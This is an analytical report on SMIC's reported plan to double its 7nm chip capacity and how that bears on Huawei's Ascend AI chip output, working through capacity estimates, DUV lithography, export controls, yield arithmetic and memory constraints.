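# SMIC's reported 2025 plan to double 7nm chip output, and what it meant for Huawei

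## The August 2025 report and the competing capacity figures

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics group, designs chips and pays foundries to make them. Its two best-known chip families are Kirin, used in its phones and laptops, and Ascend, used in data centres to train and run AI models. In August 2025 the Financial Times (FT) reported that SMIC planned to double its capacity for 7nm chips, the type needed for both families. SMIC doesn't publish its 7nm capacity, so testing the claim has to start with outside estimates, which differ by a factor of two or more for 2025.

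Until late 2020, Huawei was among the biggest customers of TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that leads the industry. US export controls then cut it off. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* that Huawei bought 4G-only phone processors from the American firm Qualcomm, then returned to its own designs in late 2023 with the Kirin 9000s, which SMIC manufactured. Huawei's supply of AI chips from TSMC took longer to end. In March 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* how shell companies had kept ordering Ascend chips from TSMC on Huawei's behalf. He wrote that a US rule of January 2025, which limited advanced production to approved customers, should have closed that route. That left Huawei with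 whatever Chinese foundries could make, and when Allen wrote, only one plant in China, SMIC's SN2 in Shanghai, had a working 7nm line.

A foundry prints many copies of a chip on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across, and then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. Plant capacity is usually measured in wafers per month (wpm). The number of usable chips per wafer depends on the area of the die and on the yield, the share of dies that work. CSIS estimated this number for the Ascend 910B, Huawei's main AI chip of 2024, whose die measures about 666 square millimetres. A wafer has the area of 106 such dies, but only about 80 whole ones fit because the wafer is round. A source told CSIS that the yield was about 20 per cent, which would mean about 16 working dies per wafer.

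Defects fall roughly at random across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one than a small die. About 41.5 per cent of Nvidia's large graphics chips made on TSMC's 7nm process were free of defects, according to CSIS, compared with more than 90 per cent of Apple's much smaller A12 phone chips. A thousand wafers can therefore yield very different numbers of chips, depending on die size.

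"7nm" refers to a generation of chip manufacturing process. TSMC began mass production at 7nm in 2018. A lower number means a more advanced process, generally one that packs more transistors into the same area, but the number no longer measures a physical length. Ahmad and Wagner found that neighbouring transistor gates on SMIC's newest process are 57 nanometres apart. SMIC began shipping 7nm chips in 2022, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, though CSIS dates production to July 2021. Export controls have kept extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which other leading chipmakers use to print their finest layers, out of China. SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and builds up fine patterns in several steps, which makes the process costlier and harder to control.

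SMIC calls its main 7nm-class process N+2. It used a denser successor, N+3, to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. Ahmad and Wagner classify N+3 as a third generation of 7nm, while others call it 5nm-class, so a count of "7nm capacity" may or may not include N+3 wafers.

### What the Financial Times reported

The FT's headline on 27 August 2025 was that China as a whole was seeking to triple its output of AI chips. The article was thinly sourced; investingLive's *China seeks to triple output of AI chips* (2025) attributes it to two unnamed people with knowledge of the plans. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025), the fullest open summary, reports that one plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of 2025 and two more would follow in 2026. Once fully ramped, all three together could surpass the current output of SMIC's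 comparable lines. SMIC also planned to double its own 7nm capacity in 2026. The day after the FT's article appeared, SMIC's shares rose 10.76 per cent in Hong Kong and 17.45 per cent in Shanghai.

Huawei told the FT that it did not plan to have plants of its own, according to a Reuters summary in The Financial Express' *China aims to triple AI chip output, reduce Nvidia's dependency* (2025). Huawei's statement and the FT's account could both be true, because the FT had established only that the three plants were intended to supply Huawei, not who owned them. A plant can serve a single customer while belonging to a partner, a local government or a shell company.

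Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis did not accept the denial. Twelve days later, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, they wrote that they believed Huawei owned and operated the plants, which fits their earlier research into a network of Huawei-linked chip plants. They also connected the plants with SiCarrier, a toolmaker that they say Huawei created and that had recently raised $2.8 billion. Nikkei Asia later reported, in *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output to meet AI demand*, that Dongguan Guangmao Technologies aimed to make chips more advanced than 10nm. The company was founded in late 2023 with backing from both Huawei and the Dongguan city government, but Nikkei did not identify it as one of the FT's three. The summaries of the FT article don't give the plants' names or sites, which makes it harder to establish whether they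 opened on time.

On paper, the doubling and the three new plants add up to the tripling. If SMIC's existing 7nm lines count as one unit, doubling them makes two, and the new plants, together slightly larger than the original unit, bring the total to a little over three. None of the summaries attributes this calculation to the FT's sources, and the timing counts against it, because two of the plants would open only in 2026, the year of the supposed tripling, and would need time to reach full production. AI chip output could also triple with fewer new wafers if SMIC shifted some 7nm capacity from phone chips to AI chips or improved its yield.

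The FT reported that the expansion would allow smaller Chinese designers, namely Cambricon, MetaX and Biren, to secure larger shares of SMIC's capacity and compete harder in the home market. Doubling SMIC's output therefore did not necessarily mean doubling Huawei's supply, even though Huawei was the largest customer for those lines. Patel and colleagues wrote that as Huawei brings other plants into operation, it frees room at SMIC for chips such as Cambricon's.

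A smaller share of a doubled total can still be more wafers. If, hypothetically, Huawei took 80 of every 100 wafers before the expansion and 60 per cent of 200 afterwards, its supply would rise from 80 to 120. Huawei's supply from SMIC would shrink only if its share fell by more than half. There is some reason to doubt that Huawei would give up much of its share. CSIS's industry sources thought it had enough influence over SMIC to restrict what its domestic rivals received. Nikkei's sources said in early 2026 that central and local governments had a key role in allocating capacity among chip designers, and that Huawei still had the most support, ahead of Cambricon and Alibaba's chip arm, T-Head.

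### Doubling from what?

Neither TrendForce nor Reuters gave SMIC's starting 7nm capacity when summarising the article. A post attributed to the FT's own reporter put it at about 30,000 wpm, which would make the target about 60,000. A post is weaker evidence than the article itself, so the 60,000 figure is less certain than the reported plan to double output.

SMIC's published totals are too broad to show which 7nm estimate is right. According to AnySilicon, the company reported capacity of about 1.097 million 8-inch wafers a month for the second quarter of 2026, but that covers every process it runs. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so the total is roughly 490,000 300 mm wafers a month. Even 60,000 wafers a month of 7nm capacity would be only about an eighth of that. SMM's *SEMI*, a bulletin on a forecast by the chip industry association SEMI, gives global capacity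 at 7nm and below as 850,000 wafers a month in 2024.

The remaining figures are outside estimates. CSIS relied on unnamed industry sources. The investment bank Jefferies gave a figure in a June 2025 report, which Combs quoted in *China's AI and semiconductor sector showing strong growth despite US export controls*. SemiAnalysis published its own forecast in September 2025 and called it conservative. Nikkei's figures come from two people briefed on a national plan. The Swiss bank UBS gave its estimate in a client note, which Tom's Hardware made public in *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*.

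| Source | Date | Wafers per month | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSIS | March 2025 | 20,000, with a target of 50,000 by the end of 2025 | SMIC only, 7nm; the first figure is production, the second a target |
| Jefferies, in Combs | June 2025 | Nearly 50,000 in 2025 | SMIC's "advanced node" capacity in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing |
| Financial Times | August 2025 | Double in 2026; about 30,000 to 60,000 if the reporter's post is right | SMIC only, 7nm capacity |
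| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | SMIC only, capacity at 7nm and below |
| Nikkei Asia | February 2026 | From under 20,000 to 100,000 in one to two years | All of China, output at the 7nm or 5nm level |
| UBS, in Tom's Hardware | Early 2026 | 30,000–50,000 in 2025, 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026 | Apparently capacity added each year by several companies; range of processes unclear |

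The CSIS and Jefferies estimates of about 50,000 may not be independent, since both could have come from the same sources. CSIS attributed the planned increase from 20,000 to a transfer of stockpiled American tools to SMIC from other Chinese plants in early 2025. Three months later, Jefferies gave nearly the same number and a similar explanation, that Beijing had inventoried such tools and redistributed them.

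UBS's figures probably describe added capacity rather than total capacity. Its note referred to a "combined capacity expansion" at multiple "advanced" plants, then gave a Chinese target of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027. If the figures are totals, China would have to go from 50,000 or 60,000 to that target in about a year. If they are additions, 2025 and 2026 together bring 80,000 to 110,000, and a third year at the same pace would reach the target or come close. Tom's Hardware instead took the 30,000 to 50,000 as China's existing capacity at 22/28nm and below, and concluded that SMIC's 7nm lines must produce considerably less. Even read as additions, the figures don't establish SMIC's 7nm capacity, because UBS did not define "advanced" in the passage that Tom's Hardware printed.

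Part of the remaining spread comes from the difference between installed capacity and output. Installed capacity is the number of wafers a plant could process each month with the tools it has, and output is the number it does process. A plant needs many kinds of tool, and the scarcest kind limits how many wafers it can process. CSIS's sources said SMIC had enough lithography machines for 85,000 wafers a month across two Shanghai plants, on 14nm and finer processes, at a time when it made only 20,000 at 7nm. Figures also vary with the period they cover. A plant that grew steadily from 20,000 in January to 45,000 in December would average 32,500 over the year, and an analyst could correctly quote any of the three numbers. Summaries of the FT article also use different terms in the comparison with Huawei's three plants, where TrendForce wrote of SMIC's current "output" and Reuters of its "production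 capacity".

Coverage also matters, though less than one might expect for the starting figures. Nikkei counted all of China, yet its figure of under 20,000 is less than half of SemiAnalysis's for SMIC alone. Hardly any other company in China was making such chips then. In March 2026, Reuters reported that Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, was still preparing a 7nm process that would make it the second Chinese foundry at that level, according to domain-b's *China’s No. 2 chipmaker prepares 7nm process as Beijing pushes semiconductor self-reliance* (2026). heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* put Hua Hong's expected volume at several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Coverage matters more for Nikkei's 100,000, which is not a target for SMIC alone because Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked companies would supply part of it.

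The starting figures must differ either because one measures capacity and the other output, or because at least one is wrong. If SMIC had tools for 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 but processed fewer than 20,000, more than half of the country's most sought-after chip capacity was idle, even though Nikkei itself described a shortage of such production as a key bottleneck for Chinese AI. Missing equipment and lines still in preparation could explain some idle capacity, but that much is hard to believe. The figure Nikkei gave as current also matches one that CSIS had published a year earlier, so it may be an old number still in circulation. Nikkei and TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) both wrote of 100,000 wafers without giving a period. Tom's Hardware read the figure as monthly, which is the industry convention and almost certainly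 right.

The estimates also cover different processes. The FT wrote about 7nm capacity, SemiAnalysis counted 7nm and below, and Jefferies used the term "advanced node". If SMIC converts an N+2 line to N+3, SemiAnalysis's count stays the same, but an analyst who treats N+3 as 5nm-class and tracks only 7nm would record a fall.

SemiAnalysis's forecast is the most useful for checking the claim of a "doubling" because it gives a level for each year. It has SMIC's capacity rising by a third from 45,000 at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026, and by another third to 80,000 in 2027, a total increase of 78 per cent. The FT's doubling would also reach 60,000 if it started from 30,000. The two accounts may therefore describe the same target but count from different dates, since 30,000 in August 2025 falls between CSIS's 20,000 for early that year and SemiAnalysis's 45,000 for the end of it. If so, SMIC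 would have made half of the planned increase before 2026 began. If the FT's sources instead meant double the capacity at the end of 2025, the target would be 90,000 based on SemiAnalysis's starting figure, which is more than SemiAnalysis forecasts even for 2027.

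## Equipment and yield: what limits SMIC's 7nm output

SMIC needs enough tools to process 60,000 wafers a month, and more still to process 90,000. The extra wafers help Huawei only if enough of the dies on them work. SMIC's difficulties with both tools and yield begin with its inability to buy EUV machines.

### Printing 7nm-class patterns with DUV light

To print one layer of a chip, a foundry coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine, or scanner, projects a pattern onto it. The foundry then develops the film, much like a photograph, and etches away the material the film leaves bare. An advanced chip needs dozens of patterned layers.

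The wavelength of a scanner's light limits how close together it can print lines. DUV scanners of the kind SMIC uses work at 193 nanometres, as Wccftech's *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* explains, while EUV machines work at 13.5. The best DUV scanners use immersion, which means they hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. The smallest pitch, or distance from one line to the next, that a single exposure can print is half the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. Immersion allows an aperture of about 1.35 at most, which puts the limit at roughly 71 nanometres. The tightest metal wiring Ahmad and Wagner found on SMIC's N+3 process has a pitch of 32.5 nanometres. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), a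 single immersion exposure can handle 28nm-class features, which is several generations short of 7nm.

Multiple patterning overcomes the limit by building one dense layer from several sparser patterns. In the simplest version, the foundry prints and etches every second line, then prints and etches the lines in between. The second set must be placed to within a few nanometres, because a misplaced line can touch its neighbour and ruin the chip.

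A self-aligned version avoids much of that risk. The foundry prints widely spaced lines, deposits a thin film over them, and etches the film off every flat surface so that it remains only on the sides of the lines. It then removes the original lines, leaving two narrow ridges for each one. Repeating the sequence gives four ridges per original line. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC uses this quadruple patterning on N+3's tightest layers, whereas TSMC's N6, a slightly less dense process, uses EUV for several layers. Doubling can reduce a 71-nanometre pitch only to about 36 nanometres, so SMIC needs the second round to reach 32.5.

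Extra exposures take up machine time. Suppose a scanner can make 90,000 exposures a month. If each wafer needs 30, it can process 3,000 wafers, but if multiple patterning raises that to 45, it can process only 2,000. Every added step also costs money and may introduce a defect. If each of a hundred extra steps spoiled one die in a thousand, together they would spoil nearly a tenth of the dies.

### Which tools SMIC had and which it lacked

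A shortage of American tools for etching, deposition, inspection and metrology held SMIC back in 2024, according to CSIS. CSIS's sources said SMIC had enough immersion lithography scanners for 85,000 wafers a month. It had stockpiled them from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, before Dutch export controls took effect in mid-2023.

Etching tools remove material through the openings in a printed pattern, and deposition tools lay down thin films of metal or insulator. Inspection tools detect stray particles and broken patterns, while metrology tools measure line widths, film thicknesses and alignment. A plant can run with too few inspection and metrology tools because they leave the wafer unchanged, but its engineers may then not discover that a step has drifted until finished chips fail their tests weeks later. CSIS therefore blamed the shortage of these tools for SMIC's poor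 yield as well as its low output.

Self-aligned patterning replaces some exposures with additional rounds of etching and deposition, which worsens the effects of any shortage of tools for those steps. A Chinese plant can therefore have plenty of scanners and still be unable to use them fully at 7nm.

The sources may have repeated the 85,000 figure from SMIC rather than derived it from a count of scanners. SMIC had earlier publicly given the same number as the maximum capacity of its two Shanghai plants, SN1 and SN2. The figure also covers a mix of processes. A 7nm wafer needs more exposures than a 14nm one, so the same scanners would support fewer than 85,000 wafers if SMIC made only 7nm wafers.

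SMIC filled much of the gap with the American tools it obtained from other Chinese plants in early 2025. CSIS's sources said the tools came from the chipmakers SiEn and Pensun and a Huawei plant in Dongguan, which had been able to buy them legally because the relevant US rules restricted particular users and uses rather than all sales to China. SiEn and Pensun had told the American sellers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14nm, and had denied any link to Huawei. They had too few customers to keep all the tools in use and were willing to sell. The sources believed that all the equipment SMIC wanted was by then installed at SN2 or waiting there.

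CSIS saw floor space as the new limit after the transfer. SMIC had planned to divide the 85,000 evenly between the plants, which would give SN2, the 7nm site, about 42,500. SMIC's reported target of 50,000 by the end of 2025 exceeded that, so the company would have had to fit more tools into SN2 or make some 7nm wafers at SN1. A target of 60,000 would fit in the two plants only if SMIC gave up much of its 14nm work at SN1. A target of 90,000 would not fit, so SMIC would need 7nm lines at other sites.

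Patel and colleagues put less weight on shortages and described how Chinese companies bought tools ahead of controls signalled well in advance. When Washington tightened its equipment rules, it routinely exempted Japanese and Dutch firms on the understanding that their own governments would adopt similar rules. In many cases those governments did so six months later or not at all, and Chinese buyers meanwhile ordered years' worth of tools. Many key suppliers earned well over 40 per cent of their revenue in China. Restricted tools could also reach China through third countries, because Japan and the Netherlands had no matching controls on re-export. Even ASML's older NXT:1980 scanners, which could still legally be shipped to some SMIC plants in September 2025, can make 7nm-class chips if the buyer tolerates low throughput and yield.

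A foundry can use stockpiled equipment to expand once, but it then has to maintain that equipment. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (December 2025) argued that SMIC had little room to raise output because restrictions limited its imports of critical equipment and spare parts. It added that the switch to Chinese tools and components was making production lines less stable. This is plausible, since engineers have to retune a process around each unfamiliar machine, but TrendForce named no tools and did not estimate the lost output.

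Three months earlier, SemiAnalysis had forecast that SMIC would no longer be the bottleneck for Ascend production by the end of 2025. Much of its apparent disagreement with TrendForce arises because the two were discussing different companies' demand. SemiAnalysis was discussing Huawei's AI chips, which it expected a memory shortage to hold back first. TrendForce was discussing Cambricon, which shares the N+2 process with Huawei and at least five other designers. SMIC could have enough wafers for Huawei's memory-limited Ascend line and still turn others away. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) still described that capacity as limited in July 2026.

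### Export controls and Chinese machines in late 2026

The rules on lithography had changed little by December 2026. The ban on EUV continued and Dutch controls covered some advanced DUV models, but older DUV machines still reached China in large numbers. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML expected China to provide about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales. The company's chief executive said that plant construction there would support demand into 2027 and beyond. ASML's sales in China go to every kind of chipmaker, so they don't show how many machines SMIC installed for 7nm.

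The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would go much further. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reports that it would cover immersion DUV machines and support for those already in China, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls. In late November, 凤凰网 (Ifeng)'s *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reported that Congress might attach the bill to the annual defence act and that legislators were still negotiating the text. On 4 December, People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) still described the bill as a proposal and reported that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, had called it "extremely unwise".

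The bill's ban on support matters most for SMIC because losing servicing and parts would gradually wear down the lines it already runs, whereas a ban on new sales would slow its expansion. Since Congress had not passed the bill, neither effect can explain how much SMIC built in 2026. The threat may have encouraged SMIC to order equipment early, as previous threats did.

Chinese immersion scanners came too late to make much difference to that year's capacity. SMIC began testing one from the start-up Yuliangsheng in September 2025, according to *Semiconductors*, an overview by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China. The overview warned that volume production can come years after testing. In July 2026, Reuters identified the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna as the maker of the first mass-produced machines, in a story carried by The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown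 immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Aishengna had reportedly absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and an older Chinese toolmaker. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT among the first customers.

Reuters' source expected the Chinese scanners to need more testing and considered them far behind ASML's. JP Morgan analysts said high-volume production depends on yield, speed, reliability and overlay, which is how accurately a scanner aligns one pattern with another. Overlay is a particular concern at 7nm because multiple patterning requires many closely aligned exposures. SMIC might do better to use the first Chinese scanners for less demanding layers or older processes and keep its ASML machines for the finer layers.

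### What the yield figures measure

If harmful defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies that escape them all is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of harmful defects per square centimetre. The Ascend 910B's die covers 6.66 square centimetres, so CSIS's yield of 20 per cent implies a D of about 0.24.

The formula fits the TSMC yields that CSIS used for comparison. Nvidia's A100, a 7nm chip from 2020, measures 826 square millimetres, and a yield of 41.5 per cent implies about 0.11 defects per square centimetre. At that density, Apple's 83-square-millimetre A12 should yield just under 92 per cent, and CSIS gives more than 90. TSMC made the A100 without EUV, so DUV alone cannot explain why SMIC's defect density was more than twice as high. Patel and colleagues also blamed export controls and SMIC's immature process. Low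 volume slows improvement too, because engineers learn from the wafers they run.

CSIS's 20 per cent figure counts only dies with no defect that affects performance. An unknown share of the others worked at reduced performance, and the rest did not work at all. Nvidia sells many of its partly working dies as cheaper models, but CSIS reported little demand for Huawei's.

That distinction may explain a much higher figure. In February 2025, the Financial Times cited two unnamed people who put the yield of SMIC's AI chips at close to 40 per cent. CSIS's sources said this was wrong, and CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted partly working dies. This is possible, because at 0.24 defects per square centimetre, about 32 per cent of 910B dies would have exactly one harmful defect. If a little under two thirds of those still partly worked, they would account for the 20-point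 difference.

Phone chips offer another check because SMIC makes them on the same process. CSIS put the yield of the processors in Huawei's Mate phones at 50 to 70 per cent. One of these, the Kirin 9020, measures 137 square millimetres according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. If 40 per cent of 910B dies were free of harmful defects, about 83 per cent of Kirin 9020 dies should have been too, well above CSIS's range. A phone-chip yield of 70 per cent implies a 910B yield of about 18 per cent, while a phone-chip yield of 50 per cent implies about 3 per cent, which fits neither account. The lower AI yield therefore looks more likely for early 2025, though CSIS's phone and AI figures both come from industry sources and could share an error.

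Morgan Stanley's estimate lies in between. The bank put the 910B's yield at 30 per cent by the end of 2025 and forecast 70 per cent by 2027, according to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, which relied on an extract posted on social media. The 2025 figure would be a reasonable improvement on CSIS's. The 2027 forecast is much harder to believe, because for a die of this size it implies about 0.05 defects per square centimetre, half TSMC's rate on the A100, unless the bank was counting partly working dies.

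TrendForce's yield estimate of about 20 per cent matches CSIS's number only by coincidence. It is for N+3 and the planned N+4, not the N+2 process that SMIC uses for the 910B. TrendForce blamed the low yield on the heavy use of multiple patterning but gave no die size, without which it is hard to judge a process from its yield.

| Source | Yield | What it covers | Implied harmful defects per cm² |
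| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSIS, early 2025 | About 20% | 910B dies that work fully | 0.24 |
| Financial Times, in CSIS, February 2025 | About 40% | AI chips, perhaps including partly working dies | 0.14 |
| CSIS, early 2025 | 50–70% | Phone processors | 0.26–0.51, for a 137 mm² die |
| Morgan Stanley, in Zafar | 30% by the end of 2025, 70% by 2027 | Forecast for Huawei's AI dies | 0.18, then 0.05 |
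| TrendForce, December 2025 | About 20% | N+3 and N+4, die size not given | Unknown without a die size |

The 2026 figures are expectations and assumptions, not measurements. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study how they were made, predicted that large AI chips would yield poorly on N+3 because of the limits of DUV and the newness of the process, and judged the process unsuitable for them. Epoch AI assumed a 70 per cent yield for the Kirin 9020 and calculated that an 800-square-millimetre die would yield 12 per cent at the same defect density.

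### What a smaller die changes

Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the 910C, joins two 910B dies. Its successor, the Ascend 950, uses two smaller dies of about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the dies smaller to improve yield, since it expected to depend much more on SMIC for the new chip.

Besides raising the yield, smaller dies fit on a wafer in greater numbers. A common approximation for that number is

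dies per wafer = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S the area of a die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by that of the die. The second subtracts the dies lost at the rim, and is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die. With d at 300 millimetres, the formula gives about 80 for the 910B, close to the 78 that Morgan Stanley used. For a die of 400 square millimetres it gives about 143.

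| | 910B die | 950-sized die |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area | 666 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield at 0.24 defects per cm² | 20% | 38% |
| Good dies per wafer | 16 | 54 |
| Two-die chips per wafer, before packaging losses | 8 | 27 |

On these assumptions, each wafer gives more than three times as many good dies. The gain in computing power is smaller, because a 400-square-millimetre die holds less circuitry. The area of working silicon per wafer roughly doubles, from about 10,700 to about 21,800 square millimetres. Real defects tend to cluster, which spares more large dies than the formula predicts and narrows the advantage of small ones.

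The comparison also assumes a constant defect density, although Huawei moved the 950 from N+2 to N+3. If TrendForce's 20 per cent yield applies to a die of 400 square millimetres, N+3 has about 0.40 harmful defects per square centimetre, and a wafer gives 29 good dies instead of 54. That is still nearly twice the 910B's 16, but the total area of working silicon is only slightly larger. N+3's denser transistors would then account for most of any gain in computing power per wafer. If the 20 per cent described a phone-sized die of 137 square millimetres, a wafer would give about one good 950 die, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's account that one version of the 950 was in mass production by early 2026.

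## How many Ascend chips the wafers could become

Analysts who estimate Huawei's output from SMIC's capacity follow the same chain of steps. They take the wafers that SMIC gives to Ascend chips, multiply by the dies that fit on each wafer and by the yield, and divide by the number of dies in a finished chip. They then subtract the chips that fail in packaging, the stage at which a plant mounts the dies and their memory together as one unit:

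chips per year = 12 × W × N × Y × P ÷ K

where W is wafers per month, N the dies per wafer, Y the die yield, P the share of chips that survive packaging and K the dies per chip.

Memory supply limits how many chips Huawei can make. Most advanced AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks of memory dies placed beside the compute dies. A 910C needs eight stacks, so 800,000 stacks are enough for at most 100,000 chips, however many compute dies Huawei has.

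### A worked example

The example below mixes inputs from two sources, so it illustrates the method and is not an estimate of actual output. According to Zafar, Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to process 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, mainly for Ascend chips. The other inputs come from CSIS, whose industry sources said roughly 75 per cent of 910Cs survived packaging.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
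| Wafers per year | 7,000 × 12 | 84,000 |
| Dies printed | 84,000 × 80 | 6,720,000 |
| Working dies | 6,720,000 × 20% | 1,344,000 |
| 910Cs assembled, two dies each | 1,344,000 ÷ 2 | 672,000 |
| 910Cs that work after packaging | 672,000 × 75% | 504,000 |

Doubling the wafers to 14,000 a month gives 1,008,000 chips, if Huawei has enough memory for them. Doubling the yield to 40 per cent instead has the same effect, so a doubling of Ascend output would not show that SMIC had doubled its capacity.

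The count also depends on which chip Huawei sells. If it sold the same dies singly as 910Bs, with the same packaging losses, it would again have 1,008,000 chips. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC's 2025 wafers to go mainly to the 910B, and the switch to the 910C to come in 2026.

At the other extreme, CSIS calculated that if SMIC used all of the 50,000 wafers a month it was aiming for to make Ascend chips, they would be enough for 400,000 910Cs a month before packaging losses, or about 3.6 million a year after them. CSIS thought this unlikely, since Huawei also needs 7nm wafers for phones, laptops and telecoms equipment.

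### The 2025 estimates and Huawei's stockpiles

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 chips to about 800,000. The lowest is from Jeffrey Kessler, the US commerce under-secretary responsible for export controls, who in June 2025 put Ascend production capacity for the year "at or below 200,000", as Combs reports. A month earlier, the broker Mizuho had forecast shipments of 700,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). DIGITIMES reported that Huawei planned for 400,000, three quarters of them 910Bs.

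Patel and colleagues called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". In September 2025, they estimated 805,000 chips, including 653,000 910Cs. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated 800,000.

Huawei's revenue offers a rough check. The company earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025, according to FT sources cited in Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026). That would be $37,500 per chip if it sold 200,000, but a 910C board sold for only about 90,000 yuan ($13,400) at the start of 2026, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). If Huawei sold 800,000, the average would be about $9,400, which is reasonable for a mix of 910Cs and cheaper 910Bs. The true number of chips would be lower if the revenue included whole servers, and higher if Huawei kept many chips for its own use. The check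 is therefore better evidence against 200,000 than for any particular higher figure. Kessler's quoted statement may also have covered only chips with Chinese-made dies.

Even an exact count of 2025 shipments would be weak evidence of SMIC's output, because Huawei had a large stock of dies made by TSMC. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei held more than two million 910B dies, while Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. The chips that Patel and colleagues counted for 2024 and 2025 together contain about two million dies, if all 507,000 of the 2024 chips were 910Bs. With a quarter lost in packaging, Huawei would have needed about 2.6 million. The TSMC stock could have met that need without any SMIC wafers on Patel and colleagues' estimate, or about three quarters of it on CSIS's lower figure.

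SMIC made Ascend dies in 2025, but Patel and colleagues expected many to go unused that year for lack of memory. They put SMIC's production at "1M 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs". If those were finished chips, the figures would be hard to reconcile with their estimate that Huawei would have made only 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 even with plentiful memory. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, treats the figures as dies, about 1.5 million in total, which fits better. At 16 good dies per wafer, that many dies would take about 7,800 wafers a month, not far from Morgan Stanley's 7,000.

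Huawei had stockpiled memory too. The United States announced controls on advanced HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline, out of 11.4 million that it supplied directly. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Both stockpiles could be used only once, so from 2026 Huawei's output depends much more on what Chinese plants can make.

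### Dies and finished chips in the 2026 estimates

A month after the FT's report, Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* described Huawei's plans for 2026. Unnamed people familiar with the plans said the company would make about 600,000 910Cs, roughly double the 2025 level, and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. The 910Cs account for 1.2 million of those dies. The other 400,000 would go into 100,000 units of a planned four-die successor, so 1.6 million dies meant only about 700,000 finished chips. The die total also included dies already in stock, so it cannot be converted into SMIC wafers. The same people called the reported target of tripling Chinese chip output unrealistic, partly because of poor yields.

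In December 2025, McGuire used a median assumption of one million Huawei chips in 2026 and an aggressive one of two million. He doubted that Huawei could catch Nvidia, and chose the aggressive figure to show that Huawei would fall far short even at that output. His aggressive figure for 2025 was 800,000, which he described as double the highest public estimates, but Patel and colleagues had published almost the same number three months earlier. McGuire credited them with a 2025 forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, whereas their report gives a similar range for 2026.

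Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips. It built this up from the memory available for each model:

- 750,000 are 950PRs, which Epoch AI thinks use ordinary memory instead of HBM. The number is Huawei's own shipping plan, which Reuters reported in March in a story carried by Hong Kong's public broadcaster as RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026).
- 430,000 are 910Cs with foreign HBM. Epoch AI assumed that Huawei had obtained 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, and had used about 7.6 million by the end of 2025. The remaining 2.8 million would fill 350,000 chips, of which 280,000 would survive packaging at a yield of 80 per cent. HBM smuggled in during 2025 added another 150,000 chips.
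- 320,000 are 950DTs, 240,000 of them with HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC and 80,000 with smuggled HBM.

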